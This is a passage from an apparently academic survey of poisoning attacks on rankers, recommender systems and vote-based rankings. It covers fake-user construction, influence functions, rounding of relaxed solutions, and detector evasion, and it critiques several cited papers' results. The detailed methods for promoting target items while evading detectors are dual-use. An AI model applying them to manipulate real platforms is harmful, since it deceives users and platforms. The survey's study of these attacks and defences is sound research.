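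In principle, a ranker with additive regret could recover from a scripted attack if the run were long enough. Attack-then-quit and the three-phase attack of Chattopadhyay and colleagues can both be scripted because they don't depend on what honest users do. The attacker can decide before the run starts which items alone will receive clicks, and for how many rounds. The MovieLens run was too short for such a recovery. The version of the method that is given $C$ starts by exploring for $10LC$ rounds. With $L = 10$ items and $C = 11{,}265$ corrupted rounds, that is 1.13 million rounds, more than twice the length of the run. Since $C$ grows with the logarithm of the run length $T$, the exploration would fit only into runs of more than about 1.2 million rounds.

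The proof also has a more basic problem. The method randomly divides an item's observations into blocks, takes the median of each block, averages the medians and converts the average back into a click rate. The medians are supposed to filter out corrupted observations if they are a minority in every block. That can work for measurements that cluster around a value, but the median of zeros and ones is whichever is more common, and a few corrupted observations can change which one that is.

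Suppose an item has 300 honest clicks in 1,000 views. In blocks of five, clicks form a majority about 16% of the time, which the method correctly converts to a click rate of 0.3. If an attacker turns 100 of the non-clicks into clicks, the share of blocks with a majority rises to about 32%, which converts to 0.4, the same as the ordinary average. Shuffling the observations leaves only the number of clicks as information, so no method of this kind can distinguish 100 forged clicks from 100 honest ones. This example contradicts the proof's assumption that the medians are unaffected by corruption whenever corrupted observations are a minority in each block.

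Other robust rankers don't rely on this estimator. Ghaffari and colleagues adapt one of them, CBARBAR, to the cascade model and sketch a proof that its regret also grows additively with $C$, though it learns more slowly when there is no attack. The argument that a ranker can survive scripted attacks therefore doesn't depend on M²UCB-V.

M²UCB-V nevertheless did well in its paper's tests, which used 529 pizza restaurants from Yelp, 500 films and 500 musical artists, with lists of ten and 40,000 rounds. The adversary inverted every observed click in the first 5% to 25% of rounds. M²UCB-V had the lowest regret at every level of corruption on the restaurants and films, and at levels up to 15% on the artists. None of the tests used an attack designed to promote an item. The tests also can't have run the ranker as its theory describes. It runs several copies of the method, each tuned to a different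 $C$ (0, 1, 2, 4 and so on). With 500 items, only the copies that assume four corrupted rounds or fewer could finish exploring within 40,000 rounds, but even the mildest attack corrupted 2,000 rounds.

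## From continuous solutions to data that can be submitted

The relaxed attacks on polls produce solutions such as 7.3 votes for A over B. Polling sites only record whole votes, so the attacker has to convert the solution, and the converted attack may require more changes to the votes or achieve less than the original. Attacks on recommender systems have the same problem with ratings, and attacks on search rankers have it with documents.

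The fractions arise because the attack uses gradients. A gradient measures how the attacker's objective changes when a variable changes by a tiny amount, so each variable must be able to take any value in a range, and the solution need not consist of whole numbers. The attacker therefore solves the continuous problem first, then converts the answer into data that can be submitted.

Real systems also restrict submissions in ways beyond requiring whole numbers. A site may offer only some pairs and accept one vote per account on each, so the attacker needs as many accounts as the largest number of votes they add to any one pair. A site with star ratings accepts one rating per account for each item. An outsider's account can't delete anyone else's record, even if the solution includes deletions. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Manipulation against Rank Aggregation*, call existing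 attacks on rank aggregation impractical because those attacks assume an ideal opportunity and an excessively capable attacker, and they study an online attack instead.

### Rounding votes

A poll of 100 items has 9,900 vote counts. Rounding to the nearest integer changes each count by up to half a vote, so it can change the data by up to 4,950 votes in total. If the fractional parts are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average change is a quarter of a vote and the total is about 2,475. That is more than twice the budget of an attacker limited to 1,000 changes, so the rounded data could fail to carry out the planned attack.

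The direction of the error matters as well as its size. The original counts are whole numbers, so rounding a count is the same as rounding the attacker's change to it. The table shows the effect of rounding when the relaxed solution adds the same amount to all 9,900 counts.

| Added to each count | Total before rounding | Nearest | Up | Down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 990 | 0 | 9,900 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 4,950 | 9,900 | 9,900 | 0 |
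| 1.4 | 13,860 | 9,900 | 19,800 | 9,900 |

Halves round up in the "nearest" column. Rounding to the nearest integer can at most double the total change, because a change has to reach 0.5 before it becomes 1. Rounding up has no such limit, and turns a budget of 990 votes into ten times as many. Rounding down keeps additions within the budget, but it turns a reduction of 0.1 into the deletion of a whole vote. An attacker who must stay within a budget can round every change towards zero, but this may leave no attack.

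The first row is a realistic case, because the static attack raises every count and a Euclidean limit favours many small changes. A limit on the total number of changed votes works better with rounding. Projecting a solution onto this limit subtracts the same amount from the size of every change and sets the small ones to zero, which leaves fewer fractions to round.

When the fractional parts are scattered, the rounding errors partly cancel. Rounding to the nearest integer shifts each count by about 0.29 votes (one standard deviation), and an item's wins minus losses depends on 198 counts, so it shifts by about 4. In a balanced poll with 20 votes per pair, that changes the item's least-squares score by 0.002. If the attacker planned gaps of 0.01 between neighbouring items, the planned order mostly survives. With two votes per pair, the score changes by 0.02, and neighbours end up in more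 or less random order.

*A Tale of HodgeRank and Spectral Method* replaces vote counts with shares of the total to avoid integer programming. Its justification is that multiplying every count by the same number leaves the ranking unchanged, and that someone with complete information can convert the shares back to counts. Converting counts to shares loses nothing, but converting back is exact only if every share equals a whole number of votes. In a poll of 900, for example, a share of 0.012 is 10.8 votes. The attacker could enlarge the poll until every count is whole, but with shares to four decimal places that may take 10,000 votes.

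Some attacks don't need the conversion. The dynamic attacker, who works with fixed scores, can add whole votes directly. Yao and colleagues treat the choice of votes as a combinatorial problem from the start, and their Adaptive Subset Selection Attack looks for a set of existing comparisons that has a large effect when altered. This search is a heuristic, so there is no proof that the set it finds is the best one.

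### Fake users in recommender systems

For a recommender, the attacker has to invent whole people. Fang, Gong and colleagues (2018), in *Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems*, let the attacker add a limited number of fake users, each of whom rates the target item and at most $n$ others, called filler items. The attacker wants to maximise the target's hit ratio, the share of normal users whose recommendation list contains it. The procedure builds one fake user at a time:

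1. Give the fake user an unknown rating for every item, anywhere between 0 and the maximum.
2. Replace the hit ratio with a smooth loss that falls as the target catches up with the items on users' lists, and reduce it by gradient steps, cutting any rating that leaves the permitted range back to the nearest limit.
3. Give the target the maximum rating.
4. Keep the $n$ items with the highest solved ratings as fillers.
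5. Throw the solved ratings away. For each filler, draw a rating from a normal distribution fitted to the normal users' ratings of that item, and round it to a permitted value.
6. Add the finished user to the data and start on the next.

Step 5 is surprising because it discards most of the optimisation's output. Fang and colleagues do this because the solved values are only approximate, and because a fake user with typical ratings resembles more normal users, which puts the target item on more recommendation lists. Typical ratings also look less suspicious. The drawn values must still be clipped to the rating scale. For example, if an item averages 4.5 stars with a standard deviation of 1, about one draw in six is above 5.5.

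Chen, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Neighborhood-based Recommender Systems*, use the same conversion against a system that has no training step to differentiate through. It predicts a user's interest in an item by adding up the ratings of the 30 most similar users, weighted by similarity. A fake user has no effect on someone unless it becomes one of those 30, so the loss has one part for entering the neighbourhood and another for lifting the target above the items already on the list. If $X_u$ and $X_f$ are the rating vectors of a normal and a fake user and $s_{uf}$ is the cosine of the angle between them, the gradient of their similarity is

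$$\frac{\partial s_{uf}}{\partial X_f} = \frac{X_u}{\lVert X_u\rVert\,\lVert X_f\rVert} - s_{uf}\,\frac{X_f}{\lVert X_f\rVert^2}.$$

The first term turns the fake user's rating vector towards the normal user's, and the second removes the part of the step that would only make the fake user's ratings larger. The gradient doesn't capture the jump when one neighbour replaces another.

With 1% fake users and lists of 20, the attack raised the average hit ratio of randomly chosen targets from 0.6% to 8.8% on FilmTrust, from 0.6% to 2.0% on MovieLens, and from 0.4% to 13.0% on a set of Amazon video ratings. Computing twice that many fake users took nine minutes for MovieLens and 28 minutes for Amazon. Using Euclidean distance to compare users made the system more robust, since a fake user's vector can point in the same direction as the vectors of many real users without being close to them.

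### What the conversion loses

Neither Chen and colleagues nor the later work on attacking matrix factorisation, described below, reports how well the fractional profiles would have done, so the loss from converting them is not measured directly. One baseline comes close to isolating what survives the conversion. In the "average attack", fake users also give the target the top rating and draw their other ratings from each item's own distribution, but they pick the filler items at random. Any advantage over this baseline must therefore come from the choice of items. With 1% fake users, the average attack reached 0.9% on FilmTrust and 2.3% on Amazon, while Chen and colleagues' attack reached 8.8% and 13.0%. On MovieLens the average attack had no effect. The optimisation is therefore useful mainly for choosing which items to rate.

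Whether the discarded ratings would have helped depends on the model. Suppose a user rated three films 5, 4 and 1, and the relaxed solution copies those ratings and adds a 5 for the target. The cosine similarity between the user's profile and the fake one is 0.79. Dropping the third film to meet a limit of two fillers lowers it only to 0.78. But if both remaining films average 3 stars and the attacker submits those averages instead, the similarity falls to 0.64, because the target's rating now makes up much more of the fake profile. The new profile may match other users better, but this user is now harder to influence.

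In the graph-based system the ratings matter less. That system recommends by a random walk, which steps from a user to an item they rated, then to another user who rated it, and so on, with higher ratings making a step more likely. A fake user helps by passing the walk from a filler to the target. If the fake user gives all ten fillers a rating of $r$ and the target a 5, and the fillers already have many ratings, the amount passed along is proportional to

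$$r \times \frac{5}{5+10r} = \frac{r}{1+2r}.$$

Rating every filler 5 gives 0.455 and rating every filler 3.5 gives 0.438, a loss of less than 4%. On Amazon video ratings, the choice of items also mattered less when there were many fake users. Fang and colleagues reached a hit ratio of 6.3% with 1% fake users, against 4.0% for the average attack, and 29.7% against 27.8% with 5% fake users.

### Differentiating through training

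Most recommenders have a training step. Matrix factorisation gives each user $u$ a vector $x_u$ and each item $i$ a vector $y_i$, and predicts a rating of $x_u \cdot y_i$. Training picks the vectors that minimise the squared error on known ratings plus a penalty on their length. The attacker needs to know how these vectors would change if a fake rating changed slightly.

Implicit differentiation gives the answer without retraining. Let $\theta$ stand for all the model's parameters, $w$ for the fake ratings and $L$ for the training loss. After training, the gradient $\nabla_\theta L$ is zero, and it has to stay zero when $w$ moves. Differentiating that condition gives

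$$\frac{d\hat\theta}{dw} = -\big(\nabla^2_{\theta\theta}L\big)^{-1}\,\nabla^2_{\theta w}L .$$

An influence function is the same calculation with $w$ as the weight of an existing record, so it estimates the effect of removing that record. The perturbation estimate for single votes in Bradley–Terry rankings works the same way.

The difficulty is the size of the matrix to invert. Fang, Gong and Liu (2020), in *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems*, used a Yelp dataset with 11,534 users and 25,229 items and vectors of length 64. That makes 2.4 million parameters, and a matrix of second derivatives with about 5.5 trillion entries. They avoid it by differentiating the training conditions one vector at a time. If the fake user has vector $z$ and gives item $i$ the rating $w_i$, then

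$$\frac{\partial x_u}{\partial w_i} = 0, \qquad \frac{\partial y_i}{\partial w_i} = \Big(\lambda I + \sum_{u} x_u x_u^\top + zz^\top\Big)^{-1} z ,$$

where the sum runs over the normal users who rated item $i$. This needs only a 64-by-64 inverse, but it is an approximation, because it holds the other vectors fixed. In reality a new rating moves the item's vector, which moves the vectors of everyone who rated the item, which moves other items. The fake user's own vector $z$ depends on its ratings as well.

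The missing terms matter for choosing fillers. In the formula, a fake rating of item $i$ changes only the predicted scores of item $i$. Rating a filler therefore can't raise the target's predicted score; it can only lower the score of a rival already on a user's list. Fillers are more useful when they make the fake user resemble many normal users, so that its top rating of the target spreads to them. This effect depends on $z$, so the gradient omits it. The attacker still benefits from the effect when the model retrains, but the gradient doesn't guide the choice of fillers toward it.

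The smooth loss narrows the search further. For each item on a user's list, it adds $1/(1+e^{-x/b})$, where $x$ is the item's lead over the target in predicted stars and the width $b$ is 0.01. The slope is more than 5,000 times smaller at a lead of 0.1 stars than at zero, so users whose lists the target misses by half a star contribute almost nothing to the direction of the attack.

The paper uses influence functions differently, to choose 400 "influential" users for the attack to concentrate on. Two details of the mathematics need correcting. First, the formula inverts the full matrix of second derivatives, which has no inverse here because rotating all the user and item vectors together changes neither the predictions nor the penalty, so the loss is flat in some directions. A pseudo-inverse, which skips those directions, gives a usable answer. Second, the paper defines a group's influence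 as the sum of its members' influences, so taking the 400 users with the highest scores is optimal, yet it describes this choice as NP-hard and proves only that a greedy algorithm achieves at least 63% of the maximum. Neither the 63% bound nor the exact solution shows how close the attack comes to the highest possible hit ratio.

The influential users made little difference in the experiments. With 0.5% fake users on Yelp, the full method raised the hit ratio from 0.15% to 22.6%, while the version that used all normal users reached 23.0% and the version that used a random 400 of them reached 16.5%. Two versions of a 2016 attack by Li and colleagues, which tries to distort all the missing ratings rather than the top of each list, reached 16.2% and 17.6%. Any set of fake users that give the target top marks therefore produces much of the effect. The next table compares the three attacks at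 1% fake users and includes the average number of honest ratings per item, calculated from the size of each dataset.

| Attack | Dataset | Fake users | Honest ratings per item | Hit ratio before | Hit ratio after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood | MovieLens | 9 | 59 | 0.6% | 2.0% |
| Neighbourhood | FilmTrust | 15 | 17 | 0.6% | 8.8% |
| Neighbourhood | Amazon video | 24 | 9 | 0.4% | 13.0% |
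| Graph | MovieLens | 9 | 59 | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| Graph | Amazon video | 51 | 5 | 0.2% | 6.3% |
| Matrix factorisation | Amazon music | 88 | 6 | 0.2% | 25.7% |
| Matrix factorisation | Yelp | 115 | 20 | 0.2% | 44.2% |

The neighbourhood attack used lists of 20, and the others used lists of 10. On most of these datasets, even an attack the size of one per cent of users gives an ordinary item several times as many ratings as it had before. The neighbourhood and graph attacks did worst on MovieLens, where real ratings far outnumber fake ones. Yelp is an exception, since it was easier to attack than the music data even though its items have more ratings.

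Chen and colleagues' fake profiles also worked when added to the training data of two recommenders they weren't designed for, one based on matrix factorisation and one on a neural network. With 2% fake users on the Amazon data, the hit ratios were 40.8% and 32.6%, compared with 17.9% on the neighbourhood system the profiles were designed for. On MovieLens they were only 2.5%, compared with 9.1%. An attacker who doesn't know the model can therefore still succeed, but how well depends at least as much on the data and the recommender under attack as on how well the profiles are optimised.

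### Neural recommenders

In *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Huang, Mu and colleagues (2021) describe a further obstacle to using gradients. Their neural network takes as input the identities of a user and an item, each coded as a long row of zeros with a single one. These identities can't be changed slightly, so the gradient disappears at the input. Treating the fake ratings as the variables brings back the two-level problem, and they estimate that solving it could take thousands of rounds of retraining for each fake user.

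They train a "poison model" instead. It starts as a copy of the victim's recommender with one fake user who has rated only the target. After normal training, they continue with an extra term in the loss that rewards putting the target on normal users' lists, so that the model drifts towards the state it would be in after a successful attack. They then use the other items this model ranks highest for the fake user as fillers. Each time they use an item, they multiply its chance of selection by a constant such as 0.9, so that the fake users don't all rate the same things.

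The reasoning is that a recommender learns to predict the ratings it was trained on, so the ratings it predicts after an attack should resemble those that caused the attack. This is plausible, but training on the predicted ratings is not guaranteed to recreate the poisoned state. On a MovieLens dataset with a million ratings, 5% fake users produced a hit ratio of 0.99% for random targets, about 1.2 times that of the best baseline. The hit ratio was 0.92% when the attacker could see only 30% of the ratings.

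Redrawing the ratings doesn't weaken the attack here, because the target system records only a 1 if a user rated an item and a 0 if they didn't. One star therefore counts the same as five, and the drawn star values serve only to make the fake users look normal.

### Documents that could exist

The problem is harder for a ranker that uses features, because the attacker may need a document that matches the chosen feature values. For a linear ranker with weights $\beta$, the pairwise logistic loss depends only on differences between documents' feature vectors. A claim that document $a$ should rank above document $b$ therefore acts as one data point, $\delta = x_a - x_b$, in an ordinary logistic regression with no intercept. Attacks on logistic regression should also work here, provided that each poisoned point is the difference between the feature vectors of two real documents.

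The most exact of these attacks is the one by Costa and colleagues, who set the training gradient to zero instead of retraining. Their reformulation removes most of the remaining difficulty. Write the loss of a record as $\phi(\theta) = \log(1+e^\theta)$, where $\theta$ is large when the model is badly wrong about it. The gradient condition contains the slope $\alpha = \phi'(\theta)$, an S-shaped curve that global solvers handle poorly. Costa and colleagues treat $\alpha$ as a separate variable and use the inequality

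$$\phi(\theta) + \phi^*(\alpha) - \alpha\theta \ge 0, \qquad \phi^*(\alpha) = \alpha\log\alpha + (1-\alpha)\log(1-\alpha),$$

in which equality holds only if $\alpha$ is exactly the slope at $\theta$. Requiring the sum of these expressions over all records to be at most zero forces every one of them to be zero, and the gradient condition turns that sum into a convex function. So one convex constraint replaces all the curves. For each poisoned record they then replace the product $\alpha x$ with a new variable $h$, where $0 \le h \le \alpha$ because features lie between 0 and 1. The only hard constraints left are products of two bounded variables.

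For a ranker, each entry of $\delta$ lies between −1 and 1, so the condition on $h$ becomes $-\alpha \le h \le \alpha$. The bounds on the coefficients need a new derivation, but the rest of the argument still works. On its own, this range doesn't rule out any single difference, since two points in the unit box can always be found to produce it. The trouble comes from what documents are like:

- Both documents answer the same query, so any feature that describes only the query has to cancel to zero.
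- Features depend on one another. Adding a word to a page changes its length and several text-matching scores together, and the number of slashes in an address is a whole number.
- Differences have to add up, because $(x_a - x_b) + (x_b - x_c) = x_a - x_c$. Ten documents form 45 pairs, but nine of the differences determine the other 36.
- If the pairs come from labels on single documents, the attacker can't insert one pair by itself. A changed label changes every pair that the document belongs to.

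Costa and colleagues acknowledge a simpler form of the problem. Some of their datasets contain scores from 1 to 10, which their attacker may set to any value in between, so a poisoned record may be impossible in practice. They point out that this extra freedom can only help the attacker, so the optimum is an upper bound on what a realisable attack could achieve. This is correct for the true optimum, but the attacks they evaluated came from a local solver, and a local solution with impossible records is neither an upper bound nor an attack that anyone could carry out. Their reformulation helps with the upper bounds, which were substantially tighter when the global solver used it within the one-hour time limit.

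The attacker can avoid inventing documents by choosing pairs from those already in the collection. With 100 documents for a query there are 9,900 ordered pairs to try, and influence functions can rank them without retraining. Adding a small weight on the false claim that $a$ beats $b$ changes the target's lead over a rival $r$ at the rate

$$\sigma(-\beta\cdot\delta)\;(x_t-x_r)^\top H^{-1}\delta ,$$

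where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The first factor is large when the current model ranks the two documents the other way round. The second is large when $a$ differs from $b$ in the same way as the target differs from the rival, after allowing for how firmly the existing data fix each weight. The attacker takes the pairs with the highest values and submits them as judgements or clicks. Every document is real, and only the preference is false. The cost of this restriction depends on the collection, since the best point in the box would pair a page with the highest possible value on each helpful feature with a page that has the lowest.

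RankSVM, a widely used ranker, is a support vector machine trained on the same feature differences. Costa and colleagues describe a 2012 attack on ordinary support vector machines that differentiates their optimality conditions, and it should extend to RankSVM under the same restrictions on documents. LambdaMART, also widely used, adds up the outputs of many decision trees, which compare features with thresholds. A small change to a feature usually doesn't move it across a threshold, so the gradient with respect to the features is zero almost everywhere. An attacker therefore has to search directly or attack a smooth substitute and hope that the result transfers to LambdaMART.

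Forging only the feedback, not the features, avoids these problems. *Effective and secure federated online learning to rank* (2024) provides some evidence that this restriction does little to weaken an attack. In its setup, many clients train a shared ranker on their own clicks, and the malicious ones either falsify their clicks or add noise to the model updates they send. On web search data, falsified clicks did more damage than noise in nearly every setting, even though the noise attack alters the model's parameters directly.

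### Plausible records and how detectors test them

Filters can remove a record that is valid but looks fake. Wang and colleagues divide these filters into three kinds: classifiers trained on known attacks, clustering methods that look for unusual groups, and methods that estimate how far to trust each record. The attacks above guard mainly against the first kind, by limiting the number of fillers and drawing typical ratings.

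Fang and colleagues tested their matrix-factorisation attack against a detector, a support vector machine that used six statistics of a user's ratings, such as how far the ratings are from other people's ratings of the same items. They trained a separate detector for each attack, on 800 of that attack's fake users and 800 normal users. This favours the defender, who in practice wouldn't have 800 labelled examples of the attack in progress. On Yelp, with 0.5% fake users, removing the flagged users cut their attack's hit ratio from 22.6% to 4.7%. The hit ratio of one version of the 2016 attack, whose fake users don't rate their fillers as normal people do, fell from 16.2% to 0.6%.

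Larger attacks still worked after filtering. With 5% fake users on Yelp, the hit ratio was 45%, about the same as an unfiltered attack with 1%. On the music data, the filtered attack with 5% did as well as an unfiltered one with between 1% and 3%. The detector therefore forced the attacker to use roughly five times as many accounts on Yelp and twice as many on the music data, which is a weak defence unless accounts are expensive.

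The detectors in the other studies missed a similar share of fake users. Fang and colleagues found that 20% to 50% passed as normal in the graph attack, and Huang and colleagues found that about 30% did in their attack on neural recommenders. False alarms limit how much stricter a detector can be. Suppose a site has 10,000 honest users and 100 fake ones. A detector that catches 70% of the fake users and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones would remove 70 fake users and 500 honest ones.

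Pairwise comparisons offer a different kind of evidence because they can contradict one another. *Detection of decision-making manipulation in the pairwise comparisons method* (Strada, Ernst and colleagues, 2024) studies an expert who fills in a matrix whose entry $c_{ij}$ is how many times better the expert rates $i$ than $j$. It describes three ways to promote an item. The naive method sets all of the item's comparisons to a single high value. The basic method copies the current leader's comparisons and multiplies them by a constant between 1.1 and 5. The advanced method does the same one entry at a time and stops as soon as the item overtakes the leader.

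They trained a neural network to recognise each method, using 10,000 generated matrices for each method and size, with five to nine items. The networks caught 89% to nearly 100% of the naive manipulations, at least 99% of the basic ones and 90% to 93% of the advanced ones. The form of the input made a large difference. Training on the raw matrices failed. With a matrix of errors, which compares each entry with the final scores, detection of the basic method fell as low as 58%. The high rates came from feeding the network the determinant of the comparisons among every three items, which works out as

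$$\frac{c_{ij}c_{jk}}{c_{ik}} + \frac{c_{ik}}{c_{ij}c_{jk}} - 2 .$$

This is zero if the three judgements agree perfectly and positive otherwise. It is 2.25 in the earlier contradictory cycle, where A beats B and B beats C two to one but A and C tie.

The formula also explains why the basic manipulation is easy to catch. Because the promoted item's row is an exact multiple of the leader's, the comparisons among those two items and any third item are perfectly consistent. Honest experts are never that consistent, and the honest matrices in the experiment all contained random errors. The dishonest matrix therefore stands out for having too few contradictions in one place, whereas the contradiction test for corrupted Bradley–Terry results detects too many. An attacker who knew this could multiply each entry by a slightly different constant. Strada and colleagues did not test the networks against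 such an attacker, and they give no separate false alarm rate.

Rounded polls can leave similar traces. An attack that adds a vote to every possible pair leaves no pair without votes, which is unusual when volunteers choose which of the 4,950 pairs among 100 items to compare.

The detectors in the matrix-factorisation and graph studies examine one profile at a time, so they miss the clearest sign of an attack, which is a sudden run of top ratings for the target. SVM-TIA, the method Huang and colleagues used, is an exception because it also looks across the suspicious profiles for items with many top ratings. An average business in the Yelp data has 20 ratings, and an attack with 0.5% fake users adds 58 more, all of them the maximum. A check for such runs would be simple to add, even if each profile looks ordinary. To get past it, the attacker would have to add the ratings slowly, include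 some lower ones or use fewer accounts, and with 0.3% fake users the hit ratio on Yelp had already fallen from 22.6% to 6.4%.

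## Experiments on rankings built from human comparisons

Researchers have tested attacks on rank aggregation with simulated votes and with three sets of real ones, in which people judged ages, ranked election candidates and ranked kinds of sushi. In 2021, Ma and colleagues used all of these to test static and dynamic attacks meant only to make the ranking wrong. Ma was also lead author of two later papers about an attacker who wants a chosen item to win. In the second, the attacker can only add votes while the poll is still running.

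### The votes and the reference orders

For the simulations, Ma and colleagues drew a random order of 10, 20, 50 or 100 items and generated votes that all agreed with it. For the age data, 94 volunteers saw two photographs at a time and picked the older person. They made 8,017 comparisons among 30 photographs, and about a fifth of the comparisons contradict the true ages. The data for what the paper calls the Dublin election come from 64,081 ballots cast in County Meath, Ireland, in 2002. Voters ranked some or all of 14 candidates, and their rankings convert to 652,817 comparisons. For the sushi data, 5,000 people ranked ten kinds of sushi, which gives 221,670 comparisons.

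Each dataset has a different reference order for calculating Kendall's tau. The age data use the true ages. The election data use the number of first-preference votes, although the ranker works from pairwise comparisons. For sushi, Ma and colleagues ran the ranker on all the comparisons, used its output as the reference, and then attacked a fifth of the data. Before any attack, tau is therefore 0.69 for ages, 0.47 for the election and 1 for sushi.

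Ma and colleagues compared both attacks with a random attack that adds 5% more comparisons and deletes 5% of the existing ones. The static attack took about 0.2 seconds for 100 items on a laptop, so computing time is not an obstacle.

### Results of the static attack

The table gives Kendall's tau after the static attack for each radius $\alpha$.

| Data | No attack | Random | $10^{-6}$ | $10^{-5}$ | $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-3}$ | $10^{-2}$ | $10^{-1}$ | 1 |
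|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 10 items | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.69 | −1.00 | −0.82 | −0.91 |
| Simulated, 20 items | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.97 | −0.47 | −1.00 | −0.48 | −0.75 | −0.76 |
| Simulated, 50 items | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.63 | −0.92 | −1.00 | −0.66 | −0.72 | −0.77 |
| Simulated, 100 items | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.98 | −0.82 | −1.00 | −0.68 | −0.69 | −0.75 | −0.83 |
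| Ages, 30 items | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.78 | −0.37 | −0.54 | −0.66 | −0.17 | −0.49 |
| Election, 14 items | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.58 | −0.38 | −0.47 | −0.47 | −0.03 |
| Sushi, 10 items | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.96 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −0.73 |

The attack completely or almost completely reversed the order in all four simulations and on the sushi data. On the age data, tau fell to −0.37 at a radius of 0.0001. Exactly reversing the ranker's own order would give a tau of −0.69 on the age data, which the attack came close to, and −0.47 on the election data, which it matched.

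Some attacks improved the rankings. The unattacked age ranking has 68 of the 435 pairs of photographs in the wrong order. Random changes reduced this to 56, and the static attack at a radius of 0.00001 reduced it to 48. The volunteers' votes were imperfect, so a change to the ranking can bring it closer to the true ages by accident. Tau for the election ranking also improved, from 0.47 to 0.58, at a radius of 0.0001. For these two datasets, tau therefore doesn't measure how much the attacker changed the ranking. That would require comparing the rankings before and after the attack, as the sushi figures in effect do.

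Ma and colleagues also report measures for the top of the list, but these are harder to trust. They report that without an attack, the age ranking had a precision of zero in its top ten. This would normally mean that none of the ten photographs that belong in the top ten were there, but then at least 100 pairs would be in the wrong order, and only 68 were. The measure probably counts a photograph only if it is in exactly the right position, in which case moving the whole list down one place would reduce it to zero. In the sushi results, the reported reciprocal rank implies that the favourite is fourth when tau is −1, but a tau of −1 means that the list of ten is completely reversed, so the favourite must be last.

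### How many votes the radii allow

Ma and colleagues state the size of each attack as a radius and show the number of changed votes only in plots. With $N$ ordered pairs, a radius of $\alpha$ lets the attacker flip at most a fraction $N\sqrt\alpha/2$ of the votes. The age data have 870 ordered pairs, so even the smallest radius in the table lets the attacker flip up to 43% of the votes, or about 3,500. A radius of about 0.000005 is enough to flip every vote if the votes are spread evenly over the pairs, and the fall to −0.37 came at a radius 20 times as large.

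The other datasets show the same pattern. In all seven rows, tau first becomes negative at a radius that would let the attacker flip every vote in an evenly spread poll. At the largest radius that left the sushi ranking unchanged, the attacker could have flipped up to 45% of the votes.

Completely reversing the ranking in the simulated data takes a large attack, whatever the method. With ten items and the same number of votes on each of the 45 pairs, the top five items win every vote against the bottom five, in 25 pairs. To reverse the ranking, the bottom five must win at least as many of these votes as they lose. Each added or deleted vote changes that balance by one, so the number of changes must be at least 25/45, or 56%, of the number of votes. The random attack made changes equal to only 10% of the votes, so its weak results don't show that the static attack's choice of votes is better.

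Two sets of frequencies that each sum to one can't have a mean squared difference above $2/N$, which is 0.0023 for the age data, so a radius larger than that doesn't limit the attack. None of the radii in the last three columns of the table limits the attack on the age data, yet tau varies between −0.66 and −0.17 across them. The variation must come from how the attack's formulas use $\alpha$.

Ma and colleagues counted the votes in the simulated polls and found that false comparisons outnumbered true ones once tau was negative. They argue that such data can produce any order, so tau need not keep falling as the radius grows. A likely and more specific cause is that large radii push all the vote counts towards the same value, leaving margins so small that unevenness in the original votes and rounding can decide the order.

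### The dynamic attack

The dynamic attacker also knows the fitted scores, so it should do at least as well. But in most cases it did worse at large radii, and its results did not improve steadily as the radius grew.

| Data | $10^{-6}$ | $10^{-5}$ | $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-3}$ | $10^{-2}$ | $10^{-1}$ | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 10 items | −0.73 | −0.73 | −0.73 | −0.73 | 0.51 | 0.38 | −0.42 |
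| Simulated, 20 items | −0.76 | −0.76 | −0.73 | −0.68 | 1.00 | 0.45 | −0.71 |
| Simulated, 50 items | −0.75 | −0.75 | −0.67 | 0.88 | 1.00 | −0.06 | −0.88 |
| Simulated, 100 items | −0.77 | −0.76 | −0.71 | 1.00 | 0.49 | −0.64 | −0.94 |
| Ages | −0.55 | −0.55 | −0.55 | −0.54 | 0.68 | −0.20 | −0.75 |
| Election | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.16 |
| Sushi | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.42 |

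In three of the simulations and on the sushi data, the attack left the order intact at one of the middle radii, although it had badly damaged the order at smaller radii. The attack brought the election ranking closer to its reference at four of the seven radii. Ma and colleagues attribute the rise and fall to regularisation, with the radius acting like a penalty that trades bias against variance. They suggest that inaccurate scores misled the attacker on the election and sushi data.

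Neither explanation accounts for the left side of the table. With ten items, a tau of −0.73 means that 39 of the 45 pairs are in the wrong order. If the attacked ranking is split into top and bottom halves, 25 pairs have one item in each half. At most six of these can be in the right order, so the clean votes favour the item from the bottom half in at least 19. Overcoming that advantage takes changes equal to at least 29% of the votes, if each pair has the same number of votes. But the Euclidean limit in the paper's supplement allows changes of only 0.2% at a radius of $10^{-6}$, and 6% at $10^{-3}$.

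The polls behind those results must therefore lie outside the stated limit, possibly because the solver wrongly assumes that all the clean frequencies are equal. Whatever the cause, the left side of the table doesn't show that knowing the fitted scores lets an attacker reverse a ranking with very few votes.

### Choosing the winner of a least-squares ranking

*A Tale of HodgeRank and Spectral Method* (2022) studies an attacker who wants to put a chosen item first and leave the others in their original order. One of the two ranking methods it attacks is HodgeRank, another name for the least-squares ranker. The attacker starts with the fitted scores and reassigns them so that the chosen item gets the highest one, the former leader gets the second highest, and so on. The attacker then looks for votes that would produce exactly those scores.

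This is much easier than the general two-level problem, because the ranker's solution satisfies one equation per item. Apart from a small regularisation term,

$$\sum_j (w_{ij}-w_{ji}) = \sum_j (w_{ij}+w_{ji})(\theta_i-\theta_j).$$

The left side is item $i$'s wins minus its losses. A ranker knows the votes $w$ and solves for the scores $\theta$. The attacker fixes $\theta$ at the target and solves for $w$, and the equations are linear in $w$ too. Many sets of votes satisfy them, so the attacker takes the one closest to the original votes in Euclidean distance. This is a convex problem, and an iterative method called ADMM can solve it. (The printed update for the attacker's votes uses the matrix built from the current scores, where the derivation requires the one built from the target scores.)

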